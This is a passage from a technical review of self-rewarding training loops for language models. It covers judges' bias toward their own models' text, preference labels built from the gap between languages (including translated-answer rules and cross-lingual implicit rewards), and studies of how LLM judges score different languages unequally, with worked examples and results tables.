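Across the three kinds of text, $\gamma$ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of five points, but it could have missed one of three or less. The models' shared taste had a far larger effect. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses a business interest in the question, though the data are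 public.

The same calculation gave a much higher $\gamma$, 14.8 points, on data from an experiment in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. A model's own passage usually repeats what the model would already say, so relying on it may reflect agreement with its content more than a preference for its style. Models also favoured passages by other models in their family almost as much as their own.

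### Human preferences and unrelated judges

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. To measure self-preference, it calculated how much more often a judge favoured answers from its own model or a related one than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. Self-preference was 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and writer, and negative in the other three.

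Judges did not always favour their own answers or those of related models. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own. The average effect was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7).

The human labels cancel out of this measure, at least when all the judges give valid verdicts on the same pairs. In the example of the 100 comparisons, the final figure is (70 − 62) − (67 − 62), which is just 70 − 67. This difference between the judge and the unrelated judges could be positive because the judge is better at recognising quality. That is a real possibility here, as the six unrelated judges included two of the weakest in the study. Using other judges as the baseline also hides any error they share with the judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and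 0 is chance, the five best judges agreed with one another at 0.46 but with people at only 0.28.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found a much smaller effect in a translation test. A model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. The researchers compared each judge's score with the average of the other two for the same text. A judge gave models from its own company 0.025 points more, and its own exact model 0.035 points more. Most of the effect came from the Google judge. The task leaves little room for taste, because the judges compare two English sentences, usually with a written statement of the meaning to look for.

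### Revisions that a program can check

Guey and Bougault used a program as the standard of quality. They collected drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capital letters, and paired each draft with an edit that the program confirmed had fixed the problem. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from another family, which saw the draft without the earlier conversation, also accepted or rejected the edit.

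Across 85 drafts by four mid-sized models, the original writers rejected 15.3% of the valid repairs and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there is no sign that models were more likely to reject repairs to their own drafts. Rejection rates were between 13.7% and 17.5% for all four groups of writers, but between 8.8% and 43.6% for the other models judging those writers' drafts, so each group's result depended mainly on how strict the other models were. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and they did not test revisions of style or argument.

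### Why the measurements differ

| Study | "Own" text | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Same model | The judge's verdicts on other models' text | −22.9 to +30.7 points |
| Żatuchin | Same model | The other models' choices | +1.9 points |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Same model or family | Six unrelated judges | −7.0 to +11.0 points |
| Burkert and colleagues | Same company | The other two judges | +0.025 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
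| Guey and Bougault | Same model and conversation | A model from another family | −5.1 points |

Part of the difference comes from the baselines. Żatuchin's calculation removes whatever makes a text attractive to all the judges, while Yang and colleagues' baseline leaves it in. A model whose style most judges like will therefore look neutral by Żatuchin's method and biased by Yang's. The tasks also differ in how much they leave to taste. The effect is small or absent when the judge checks a specific instruction or meaning, and larger when it rates overall quality or naturalness.

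An average can also hide differences between models. The positive and negative biases in Yang and colleagues' 20 models, for example, would largely cancel out in a pooled estimate. Anyone building a self-rewarding loop therefore has to test the model they plan to use on the kind of task they plan to train it for.

### What cancels within a pair

What follows is reasoning about the loop, not an experimental result. Suppose the judge's score for one of its own model's answers is

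$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b + c\,\ell(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is a fixed bonus for the model's own text, $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives the answer, and $c$ is how strongly the judge favours predictable text. In a standard loop, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so the difference between their scores is

$$s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2) = q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) + c\,\big(\ell(x,y_1) - \ell(x,y_2)\big)$$

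The bonus $b$ cancels out, so a judge that adds half a point to everything its own model writes will choose the same pairs as a judge that adds nothing. Most of the studies above measure something close to $b$, so a high value in them does not show that a model is unfit to compare its own answers.

The last term remains. Suppose two answers have average token probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.6, so the logs of these probabilities differ by 0.29. If $c$ is 1, the more predictable answer gets a 0.29-point advantage, and the judge chooses it even if the other is better by 0.2. DPO then makes predictable answers even more likely, which can widen the difference in the next round. Like sharpening, this helps only where the model's typical answers are right.

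The scoring method affects the size of $c$. When the self-reward is the log-probability, the score measures only predictability. The implicit reward corrects for how predictable the answer was under the reference model. Written marks and the probability of "Yes" have no such correction, so any bias the judge has toward predictable text carries over into the score.

A judge's bonus for the model's own text may not cancel completely, even when both answers come from the model. If scores stop at 5 and the judge adds a point to answers that deserve 4 and 5, both get 5 and the loop loses the pair as training data. The bonus may also depend on the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, models preferred their own answers to other models' answers more strongly, on average, when their own answers were wrong. If a judge adds 0.2 points to the model's right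 answers and 0.5 to its wrong ones, a wrong answer gains 0.3 points on a right one whenever the two are paired. That would do more damage in a loop than a much larger bonus that applied equally to both.

The fixed bonus can change which answer wins when the judge compares the model's answers with someone else's. Suppose a developer adds human answers to the candidates, and the judge gives its own model's text a bonus of 0.3. A model answer worth 3.8 then scores 4.1 and beats a human answer worth 4.0, so DPO trains the model away from the better answer. The bonus doesn't affect human or outside data if the labels come from a source other than the judge, as in SPIN and DICE.

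The effect of this bias is harder to predict when a pair combines answers from different stages of training. In the temporal self-rewarding method, if the current model gives a bonus to its own style, it would be more likely to reject the initial model's answers, including the good ones. But the older answers may be similar enough to get most of the same bonus. The results for related models in *PRIMEAPE* were mixed, so they don't show which is more likely.

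Żatuchin's calculation suggests a way to test this argument. Developers could keep the answers that M1, M2 and M3 wrote to a common set of prompts, add answers from people and unrelated models, and have all three models judge all the answers. If $\gamma$ rises when they add later models, that would indicate growing self-preference. To estimate $c$, they would need outside quality ratings for the answers. They could then check whether each judge gives higher marks to the more predictable of two equally good answers by the same model.

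## Using the gap between languages as the reward

A loop can build preference pairs without scoring any answers. SPIN, for example, always labels the human-written answer "chosen". *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar fixed rule, but the model writes both answers. Most language models perform best in one *dominant language*, usually English, because they were trained on more text in it. The rule is therefore to treat an answer first written in English as better than one first written in another language.

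### One prompt, two pairs

Suppose the prompt is a request for advice on a job interview, in English and in German. The procedure is as follows:

1. The model answers the English prompt in English and the German prompt in German.
2. The same model translates each answer into the other language.
3. For the German prompt, a script labels the translated English answer "chosen" and the original German answer "rejected".
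4. For the English prompt, it labels the original English answer "chosen" and the translated German answer "rejected".

In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt and an arrow for translation, the two kinds of pair are

$$x^{\text{de}}:\; y^{\text{en}\to\text{de}} \succ y^{\text{de}} \qquad\qquad x^{\text{en}}:\; y^{\text{en}} \succ y^{\text{de}\to\text{en}}$$

With several other languages, each gets its own pair, and the English pair uses an answer from one of them at random.

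Training uses DPO with the current model as the reference, plus a term that rewards making the chosen answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer and $\alpha$ is 1. DPO alone can leave the chosen answer less likely than before, and the added term works against this. If the model gives every token of the chosen answer a probability of 0.6, the term adds 0.51 to the loss, and at 0.8 it adds only 0.22. It is also the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so part of the method consists of imitating the chosen answers.

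No judge reads the answers, so there are no ties to discard, no judging examples to collect and no scores that can drift. But the rule can't detect cases where the English answer is wrong and the German one is right. The method also isn't fully self-contained, since Yang and colleagues translated 1,000 English prompts into the other languages with Google Translate.

### How often the rule is right

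They tested the rule on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 as an external judge. GPT-4 first gave the answers to 100 instructions scores out of ten, then compared the two answers in each of 100 preference pairs per language.

| | English | Spanish | French | Italian | German | Russian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for the original answer | 9.60 | 8.34 | 6.43 | 6.66 | 4.69 | 2.21 | 0.76 |
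| Mark for the translated answer | 8.03 | 9.32 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 7.89 |
| Label accuracy | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The translated answers come from English in every column except the English one, where they come from the other languages. The rule was right more often than not in all seven languages, and was most reliable where the model's own answers were worst. The evidence is weak for Spanish and Italian. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 57% could be chance.

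Whether the rule is right depends on $g$, how much better the English answer is than the other one, and $t$, how much quality an answer loses in translation. (Treating $t$ as equal in both directions is a simplification.) In the other language, the chosen answer was translated, so its advantage is $g - t$. In English, the rejected answer was translated, so the chosen answer's advantage is $g + t$. If $g$ is 1.0 and $t$ is 0.3, the advantages are 0.7 and 1.3, and the rule is right on average in both languages. If training then reduces $g$ to 0.2, the advantages become −0.1 and 0.5. The rule is now wrong on average in the other language, but it still labels the translation "chosen".

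The reward signal weakens as training narrows the gap between languages. After the first round, label accuracy for German and Russian fell towards the level of Spanish and French. It also fell sharply for Japanese, which was not among the training languages. Yang and colleagues expect the gains to level off as the languages converge, but note that English also improves, which keeps some of the gap open.

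The English label stays correct even if $g$ falls to zero, because the rejected answer is always a translation. This may help explain why English improved at all. The researchers credit the rejected answers. A model can learn from them to avoid the faults of translated English without learning anything new about the subject.

### Which languages gained

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for two rounds on English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. The table shows its win rates in per cent against GPT-4 Turbo, which also acted as judge, on X-AlpacaEval, a multilingual version of AlpacaEval. The last column is calculated from the others.

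| Language | M0 | M1 | M2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.90 | 30.11 | 34.09 | 9.2 |
| Spanish | 18.08 | 21.82 | 21.21 | 3.1 |
| Russian | 7.81 | 18.01 | 19.25 | 11.4 |
| German | 8.65 | 16.87 | 16.02 | 7.4 |
| French | 14.18 | 17.51 | 20.34 | 6.2 |

Performance improved in all five languages, but only Russian gained more than English. In the second round, Spanish and German fell slightly, while English gained another four points.

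Whether the gap between languages closed depends on the judge, the model and the task. The next table shows English's lead over the mean of the other four languages, in percentage points, calculated from published scores.

| Model and measure | M0 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 12.7 | 11.6 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 12.2 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
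| Llama-3-8B, win rate, GPT-4o as judge | 19.1 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 10.5 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy in mathematics | 23.1 | 11.7 | 11.1 |

For Llama-3-8B, English's lead grew by about two points according to GPT-4 Turbo and halved according to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores show a much larger gain in Russian, from 8.35% to 28.37%, and a smaller one in English, from 35.12% to 39.78%. It is unclear which judge is more reliable, because GPT-4o ran with settings tuned for GPT-4 Turbo, a judge's standards may differ between languages, and the paper reports no human ratings. Relative to the other languages, though, English's lead shrank with both judges, from 2.0 to 1.8 times their mean win rate with GPT-4 Turbo and from 2.2 to 1.3 times with GPT-4o.

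Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B to imitate its own translated English answers, with no rejected answers, produced about three quarters of the full method's gain outside English. Imitation raised the mean win rate in the other four languages from 12.2% to 17.4%, while two rounds of the full method raised it to 19.2%. In German, imitation did slightly better than the full method. Using pairs of preferred and rejected answers had a clearer advantage in English, where imitation lowered the win rate from 24.90% to 21.88%.

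Scores on translated versions of standard benchmarks barely changed. For instance, average MMLU accuracy across the five languages and Chinese went from 56.7% to 56.9%. The training therefore doesn't seem to have damaged the model's general knowledge.

### Thai, Bengali and Swahili

In a separate run with three languages that Llama-3-8B handles badly, GPT-4o as judge gave these win rates in per cent:

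| Language | M0 | M2, own translations | M2, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.12 | 39.27 | 38.38 |
| Thai | 2.79 | 28.07 | 29.10 |
| Bengali | 1.05 | 4.49 | 5.99 |
| Swahili | 1.01 | 2.07 | 3.45 |

Thai improved greatly, but Bengali and Swahili remained close to zero and fell slightly further behind English. The rule needs a model that can at least translate into the language, because it uses that translation as the chosen answer. Google Translate helped a little in all three languages, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Yang and colleagues attribute the limit to pretraining, which gives a model most of its ability in a language. Later training can only partly make up for weak pretraining.

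### Answers in the wrong language

Part of the improvement probably came from the model learning to answer in the language of the prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct often answers Russian or Japanese prompts in the wrong language, typically English. The judge's instructions specify an answer in the language of the prompt, so a good answer in English can lose to a mediocre one in Russian. This explains how the model's answers to Japanese prompts could average 0.76 out of ten, while translations of its English answers averaged 7.89.

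The rule directly corrects a model that answers a Russian prompt in English, because the rejected answer is in English and the chosen one is in Russian. Language is the most obvious difference between the two answers, so the model will learn it first from DPO. Suppose half of a model's answers to Russian prompts are in English and lose every comparison, while the other half are as good as the translations. Label accuracy would be 75%, even though the rule carried no information about the content of the answers.

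Three comparisons support this explanation. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a far more capable model, scored 39.74% in English but only 9.14% in Russian and 9.48% in German, hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter version, so a lack of ability is unlikely to have held both models back. The smaller model's gains in Russian and German also came almost entirely in the first round, as one would expect from a habit that is easy to correct. Qwen2-7B, which seldom answers in the wrong language, gained 10.5 points in English but only 6.0 in Russian and 2.7 in German, so the gap between English and the other two languages widened.

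The gains still have value, since a Russian speaker wants an answer in Russian. But a language detector could find the same errors without any theory about which answers are better, and an instruction to reply in Russian might prevent many of them. The paper doesn't report how often the chat models answered in the wrong language before and after training, or how the original model would have scored with such an instruction.

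The mathematics experiment does include these controls. Its prompts specified the language, and at the start only 7.6% of Russian solutions and under 2% of Spanish, German and French ones were in the wrong language. Accuracy on 250 school problems still rose by 10 to 18 points in these four languages and by 2 points in English, to 72%. This is the best evidence that the method can transfer ability from English. However, the researchers kept only solutions with correct reasoning in English, which required an outside source of right answers that the chat experiments lacked.

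Rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself keep a model in the right language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematical problems in Ukrainian with a reward for accuracy alone. The model's reasoning drifted out of Ukrainian. Adding a reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented this, but accuracy improved noticeably less.

### Translated style and local content

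In every language but English, the chosen answer is a translation and the rejected one is not. The model may therefore learn to write less naturally in those languages, producing German that reads like translated English, for example. In English the roles are reversed, so the same training teaches the model to avoid a translated style, and English speakers get more natural answers.

Yang and colleagues discuss a narrower worry, that training a model on translations could give it an unfair advantage on translated tests. They reply that the training answers came from the model while the tests came from other translation systems, and that language models translate fluently. They did not ask native speakers how the answers read, and neither point shows this. They do acknowledge as a limitation that the model's translations may contain artefacts that lower the quality of its answers.

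Local content is harder to protect. Suppose someone in Berlin asks in German which number to call for an ambulance. The model might answer 911, the American number, in English and 112, the correct number, in German. The rule would translate the English answer and label it "chosen". The same could happen with questions about tenancy, tax or school holidays, wherever the language of the prompt is a clue to where the user lives.

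The experiments could hardly have detected this. The training and test prompts were both English instructions translated into other languages, so questions that only make sense in one country would be rare in both. The stable benchmark scores don't rule it out either, because those benchmarks were also translated from English.

Using English as the standard is common in this field. For mathematics problems, *Align to the Pivot* (2026) gives a solution in another language a reward of 1 if its result matches the model's own English result and 0.1 if it doesn't. It treats accuracy in English as an upper bound. An English standard is reasonable in mathematics because the right answer is the same in every language, but if the model's English result is wrong, a solution that repeats the error still gets the higher reward.

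Other methods don't use a fixed standard language. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) has the model translate a problem into several languages, answer it in each and use the agreement among the answers as the reward. It reports average gains of 7.8% to 21.7% across ten languages on a test of school mathematics. The reward is a form of voting, so it can still reinforce an error that the model makes in most languages. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a separate component to choose which languages the model draws on, and scores the answers by their similarity in meaning to reference answers. Those references provide a check from outside the model, but applying the method takes more resources as a result.

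### Scoring answers against the English prompt

The fixed rule treats every English answer as better by the same amount. A successor method, from *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), goes back to scoring individual answers. It starts from a model already trained with DPO on English preferences and uses that model's implicit reward to rank answers in other languages.

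For a German prompt, the model writes ten answers in German. It then scores each one as if it were a reply to the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer in German:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}^{\text{en}})}{\pi_I(y \mid \tilde{x}^{\text{en}})} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $\tilde{x}^{\text{en}}$ is the English prompt with that instruction, $\pi_I$ is the model before its English preference training, and the last term is a length penalty, set separately for each language. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for the original German prompt. The model wrote both answers in German, so the pair no longer compares a translation with an original.

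The English prompt matters because the model learned its preferences from English prompts. When answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French were scored against an English prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the resulting labels 61% to 69% of the time, on 100 pairs per language. Agreement was 54% to 57% when the prompt was in the same language as the answer. It was 46% to 48%, no better than guessing, when the answers were translated into English before scoring. One round of training on the labels from translated answers made the model worse in all four languages.

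The experiments used 3,000 prompts per language and a version of Llama-3-8B trained on public English data. Over two rounds, the average length-controlled win rate on X-AlpacaEval rose from 12.27% to 18.24%, and the raw win rate from 13.71% to 26.43%. A length penalty accounts for about half of the first round's length-controlled gain, since the average reached 16.52% with the penalty but only 14.25% without it.

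Yang and colleagues also ran the new method from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they had started from with the fixed rule. The average length-controlled win rate rose from 13.74% to 20.10% and then 22.02%. With the fixed rule, it had risen from 13.74% to 17.59% and then fallen to 16.79%, and Spanish had ended below where it started. English's lead over the mean of the other four languages fell from 12.2 to 7.6 points with the new method, but had ended at 12.9 with the fixed rule (again calculated from the published scores). The new method did better on both measures, though it differs from the earlier one in several ways at once, including the length penalty and the choice among ten answers.

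The weakest languages again gained least. In one run, raw win rates rose from 14.17% to 29.55% in Thai, from 4.35% to 14.09% in Bengali and from 3.43% to 6.28% in Swahili. English rose from 17.35% to 32.06% in the same run, but its length-controlled win rate ended almost where it began. The method's standard for a good answer still comes from English preferences, and the researchers leave adapting it to particular cultures for future work.

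### An outside scorer for every language

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) also compare answers within one language, but they replace self-scoring with a separate reward model, built on a multilingual language model and trained on English preferences. They argue that such a model can be useful even if its scores in Danish and Italian are not on the same scale, because DPO needs only the order of two answers.

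The researchers translated 20,000 prompts into six European languages, and the model in training wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language. The chosen answer is the one with the highest score. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean, because earlier work in English had found that this worked better than using the lowest-scoring answer. For example, if the scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, the rejected answer is the one that scores closest to −2.

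When the training covered all the languages together, answers in each language were chosen about as often as they were rejected. English answers had not simply become the chosen ones, so the labels didn't reduce to the fixed rule of the 2024 method.

On a set of standard tasks, the effects were small. EuroLLM-9B's average score changed by −1.3 to +1.2 points, depending on the language, and aya-3B's by −0.5 to +0.6. Supervised fine-tuning on translated data, by contrast, lowered EuroLLM-9B's average by 3.8 to 9.9 points. Training Llama-3-8B to imitate translations had helped, but they were translations of the model's own answers, and the tests were open-ended.

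On open-ended requests, the improvement was larger but depended on the judge. The figures below are length-controlled win rates (%) against the same model before training, so 50 means no change.

| Judge | EuroLLM-9B, range over seven languages | aya-3B, range over seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8 to 58.4 | 55.5 to 66.3 |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | 51.1 to 56.9 | 47.4 to 54.9 |

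According to the second judge, Magistral, aya-3B became slightly worse in Danish and English. Magistral scored 78.9% on a multilingual test of judging, against 90.8% for the first judge, which is a reason to trust Magistral less. But the first judge may share some preferences with the reward model that chose the training pairs, since both are based on Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues did no human evaluation that could decide between these explanations.

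They also trained EuroLLM-9B separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and it improved on the original model in all four. These results are more encouraging than those for Bengali and Swahili, but all the languages in the study are European and use the Latin script. When EuroLLM-9B trained on pairs of answers that aya-3B had written, its gains were smaller and often disappeared, so an outside scorer seems to work best on the model's own answers.

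## Whether the judge treats languages unequally

A judge that ranks English answers well may rank Swahili answers badly, and a self-rewarding loop in several languages would train on both sets of rankings. Researchers use "language bias" for three separate problems. The first is a shift in scores. If a good answer deserves 4 out of 5 and a poor one 3, the judge might give the Hindi versions 4.5 and 3.5, which still puts them in the right order. The second is lower accuracy in Hindi, where the judge often ranks the poor answer above the good one. The third is a language preference, where the judge regularly picks a good English answer over an equally good Hindi one. A judge can have any of these problems without the others, and they affect training differently.

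### Accuracy in different languages

The most controlled comparison covers only English and Chinese. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) used the 419 items of LLMBar. Each item has an instruction and two answers, one of which objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini was instructed to keep all the errors as it translated every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders and could declare a tie, which counted as half right.

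| Judge | Accuracy, English (%) | Accuracy, Chinese (%) | Accuracy, mixed (%) | Verdicts changed, Chinese (%) | Verdicts changed, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 10.7 |

All four judges did best in English. The drop in accuracy in other languages understates how many verdicts changed, because some wrong verdicts became right. With ties counted as wrong, about 10% of GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts went from right in English to wrong in Chinese, and about 4% went from wrong to right.

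Language may not be responsible for all of these changes. Yin did not test how many verdicts rewording the English alone would change, and swapping the order of two English answers changed 12.1% of verdicts on average. No bilingual person checked the translations either, so if GPT-4.1 Mini accidentally fixed an error in the worse answer, the Chinese comparison was harder than the English one. Leaving out 19 items that an automatic check flagged as risky lowered the share of changed verdicts only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

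Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested seven judges in 15 languages. Each judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, with both answers in the same language. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. The judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, although the web has less Italian text, so the amount of training data does not fully explain the differences. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. This test measures knowledge as well as judgement, but a self-rewarding model needs both to label its answers correctly.

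*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found a larger drop in a smaller judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study damaged good answers, for example by deleting sentences or changing numbers, and tested whether the model preferred the originals. Leaving out ties, it did so 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77.0% in Arabic and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict for only 48% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. Many self-rewarding experiments use models of this size, but the evidence is thin, with only ten original answers per language. The damage may also differ between languages, since one method removes capitalised or name-like words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters.

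In *PRIMEAPE*, judges agreed with people's preferences more in Hindi than in English or the five other languages tested. The median macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the verdicts "A", "B" and "tie", was 56.2 in Hindi and between 35.4 and 44.5 in the other six. Ties may explain much of this difference. Judges declare far fewer ties than people do, and the annotators declared a tie on overall quality for only 2.0% of Hindi pairs, compared with 33.5% of Urdu pairs. Mikhailov and colleagues warn that the differences can't be attributed to language alone, because the English part has additional tasks and older models' answers.

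A judge can be more accurate in a weak language than in English. In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested twelve judges and reward models in 18 languages. In languages with little text on the web, accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English on questions about rhyme, spelling and sound, and 18.4% lower on recognising safe answers, but it was higher on mathematics. A Qwen model had written the mathematics solutions, and Son and colleagues think its mistakes were more obvious in the languages it knew less well. The same may be true of a self-rewarding model, which judges its own answers, so its labels in a weak language could be better than tests on translated answers suggest.

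### Higher marks for the same content

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges and reward models the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The average score from the four prompted judges ranged from 3.20 out of five in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with 3.25 in English. The four reward models gave English the lowest average score of the 23 languages. Their scores tended to rise as a language's share of web pages fell, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Two further judges showed the same pattern. The gap between the highest and lowest language was about 0.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and between 0.7 and 1.3 points for Qwen3-32B.

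The translations came from *M-RewardBench*, a multilingual version of RewardBench. Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe them as professional human translations, while Son and colleagues describe them as machine translations. Bad translations would normally lower an answer's mark, so they probably didn't cause the higher marks in Hindi, though they could hide some of an answer's faults.

Uncertainty may be one cause, since the reward models tended to give higher scores in languages whose text was harder for them to predict. But within a single language, less predictable answers to chat prompts often got lower scores. Language also still affected scores after the researchers controlled for predictability, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

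A test of whether a judge ranks two answers correctly will miss this kind of shift. On safety prompts, one reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but the same cut-off score accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Accuracy itself also showed large gaps, although Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe it as uniformly high. On chat prompts, the same reward model was right on 99% of English pairs and 74% of Hebrew pairs, and another model's accuracy fell from 97% to 56%. Their measure also counts a tie as correct, although a tie gives a self-rewarding loop nothing to train on.

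### When English competes with another language

Zhou, Luo and colleagues also had their judges choose between an English answer and one in another language, where only one was right. They measured the preference for English as

$$\text{preference} = \text{Acc}(\text{right answer in English}) - \text{Acc}(\text{right answer in the other language})$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time when the right answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in German, its preference for English is 20 points. It then picks the English answer in 60% of all comparisons, whereas a neutral judge would pick it in 50%.

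When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers to those in most other languages, despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was in the other language, the results varied by judge. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the language of the question. Judges tended to prefer text they could predict more easily, but the correlation was modest (about −0.3 to −0.4) and did not fully explain the language preference.

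Yin instead tested equally good answers by pairing the better English answer to each LLMBar instruction with its Chinese translation and allowing ties. The four judges declared a tie in 82.3% to 97.5% of comparisons. In the rest, each judge chose the Chinese answer more often than the English one. Claude Haiku had the clearest preference, choosing Chinese in 15.0% of all comparisons and English in 2.6%.

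### Why the findings seem to conflict

These studies variously find that judges favour English, favour Chinese, or give higher marks in languages with little web text. Differences in which answers the judges saw and which verdicts they could give explain much of the conflict.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the worse answer from each pair, partly because the better answers often scored near the maximum. Son and colleagues scored both good and bad texts in 122 languages. In languages with little web text, bad texts got higher scores than in English, and good texts got lower ones. For example, one judge scored a coherent reading test 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, and an incoherent one 1 in English but 5 in Amharic. It justified these scores by citing faults and strengths that the texts did not have.

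Suppose a judge gives a good answer 4.6 in English and 4.0 in Swahili, and a bad answer 2.0 in English and 2.6 in Swahili. A study of only bad answers would find that the judge scores Swahili higher than English, and a study of only good answers would find the opposite. Both would be correct, but for training it matters more that the gap between good and bad answers is 2.6 points in English and only 1.4 in Swahili.

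A narrower gap does not by itself create a preference for English. In this example, a good answer in either language beats a bad answer in the other by 2.0 points. The preference that Zhou, Luo and colleagues found must have another cause.

The difference between their result and Yin's may come partly from whether the judge could declare a tie. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of equally good answers, declares 90 ties, and picks Chinese seven times and English three times. If it then has to choose in the 90 tied cases and picks English in 60 of them, English wins 63 of the 100 comparisons. The same judge would seem to favour Chinese when ties are allowed and English when they are not. The two studies also used different judges and tasks, and Yin's results cover only Chinese, which has far more web text than Swahili or Yoruba.

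### What remains when both answers are in one language

In the simplest multilingual loop, the model writes several German answers to a German prompt and ranks them against one another. A simple model of its score for an answer of quality $q$ in language $\ell$ is

$$s = a_\ell\, q + b_\ell + \varepsilon$$

where $b_\ell$ is the shift for that language, $a_\ell$ measures how strongly the score responds to quality, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. For two answers in the same language, the difference is

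$$s_1 - s_2 = a_\ell\,(q_1 - q_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

The shift cancels out, as does a judge's fixed bonus for its own model's text, but a smaller $a_\ell$ makes the judge rank pairs correctly less often. Suppose the better answer leads by one point in quality, and random error adds noise with a standard deviation of one point to the difference in scores. The judge then ranks the pair correctly 84% of the time if $a_\ell = 1$, but only 69% of the time if $a_\ell = 0.5$. When scores are whole numbers, the narrower range from a smaller $a_\ell$ also produces more ties, and so fewer pairs.

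Lower accuracy weakens training more than proportionally, because wrong labels cancel out right ones. If a share $p$ of the labels is correct, the net signal per pair is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This falls from 0.6 at 80% correct to 0.2 at 60% correct, so the loop needs three times as many pairs for the same push towards better answers. The hypothetical figures below combine this with the effect of ties.

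| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pairs left after ties | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| Correct labels | 80% | 60% |
| Net signal per pair | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total (pairs × net signal) | 5,100 | 1,200 |

Although both languages start with the same number of prompts, English gets more than four times the useful signal. The calculation assumes that wrong labels are random. If the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly in Swahili, training will reinforce it. But the languages share the model's parameters, so Swahili could benefit from what the model learns in English.

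The scoring method can increase or reduce the inequality. In *M-RewardBench* (2024), Tülu 2 13B, scored by its implicit reward, was right on 73.6% of German pairs but only 57.5% of Persian ones, a net signal of 0.47 against 0.15. Gemma 2 9B, which gives its verdicts as text, was right on 77.5% and 75.5%, respectively. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, but it is a reason to test an implicit reward in every training language.

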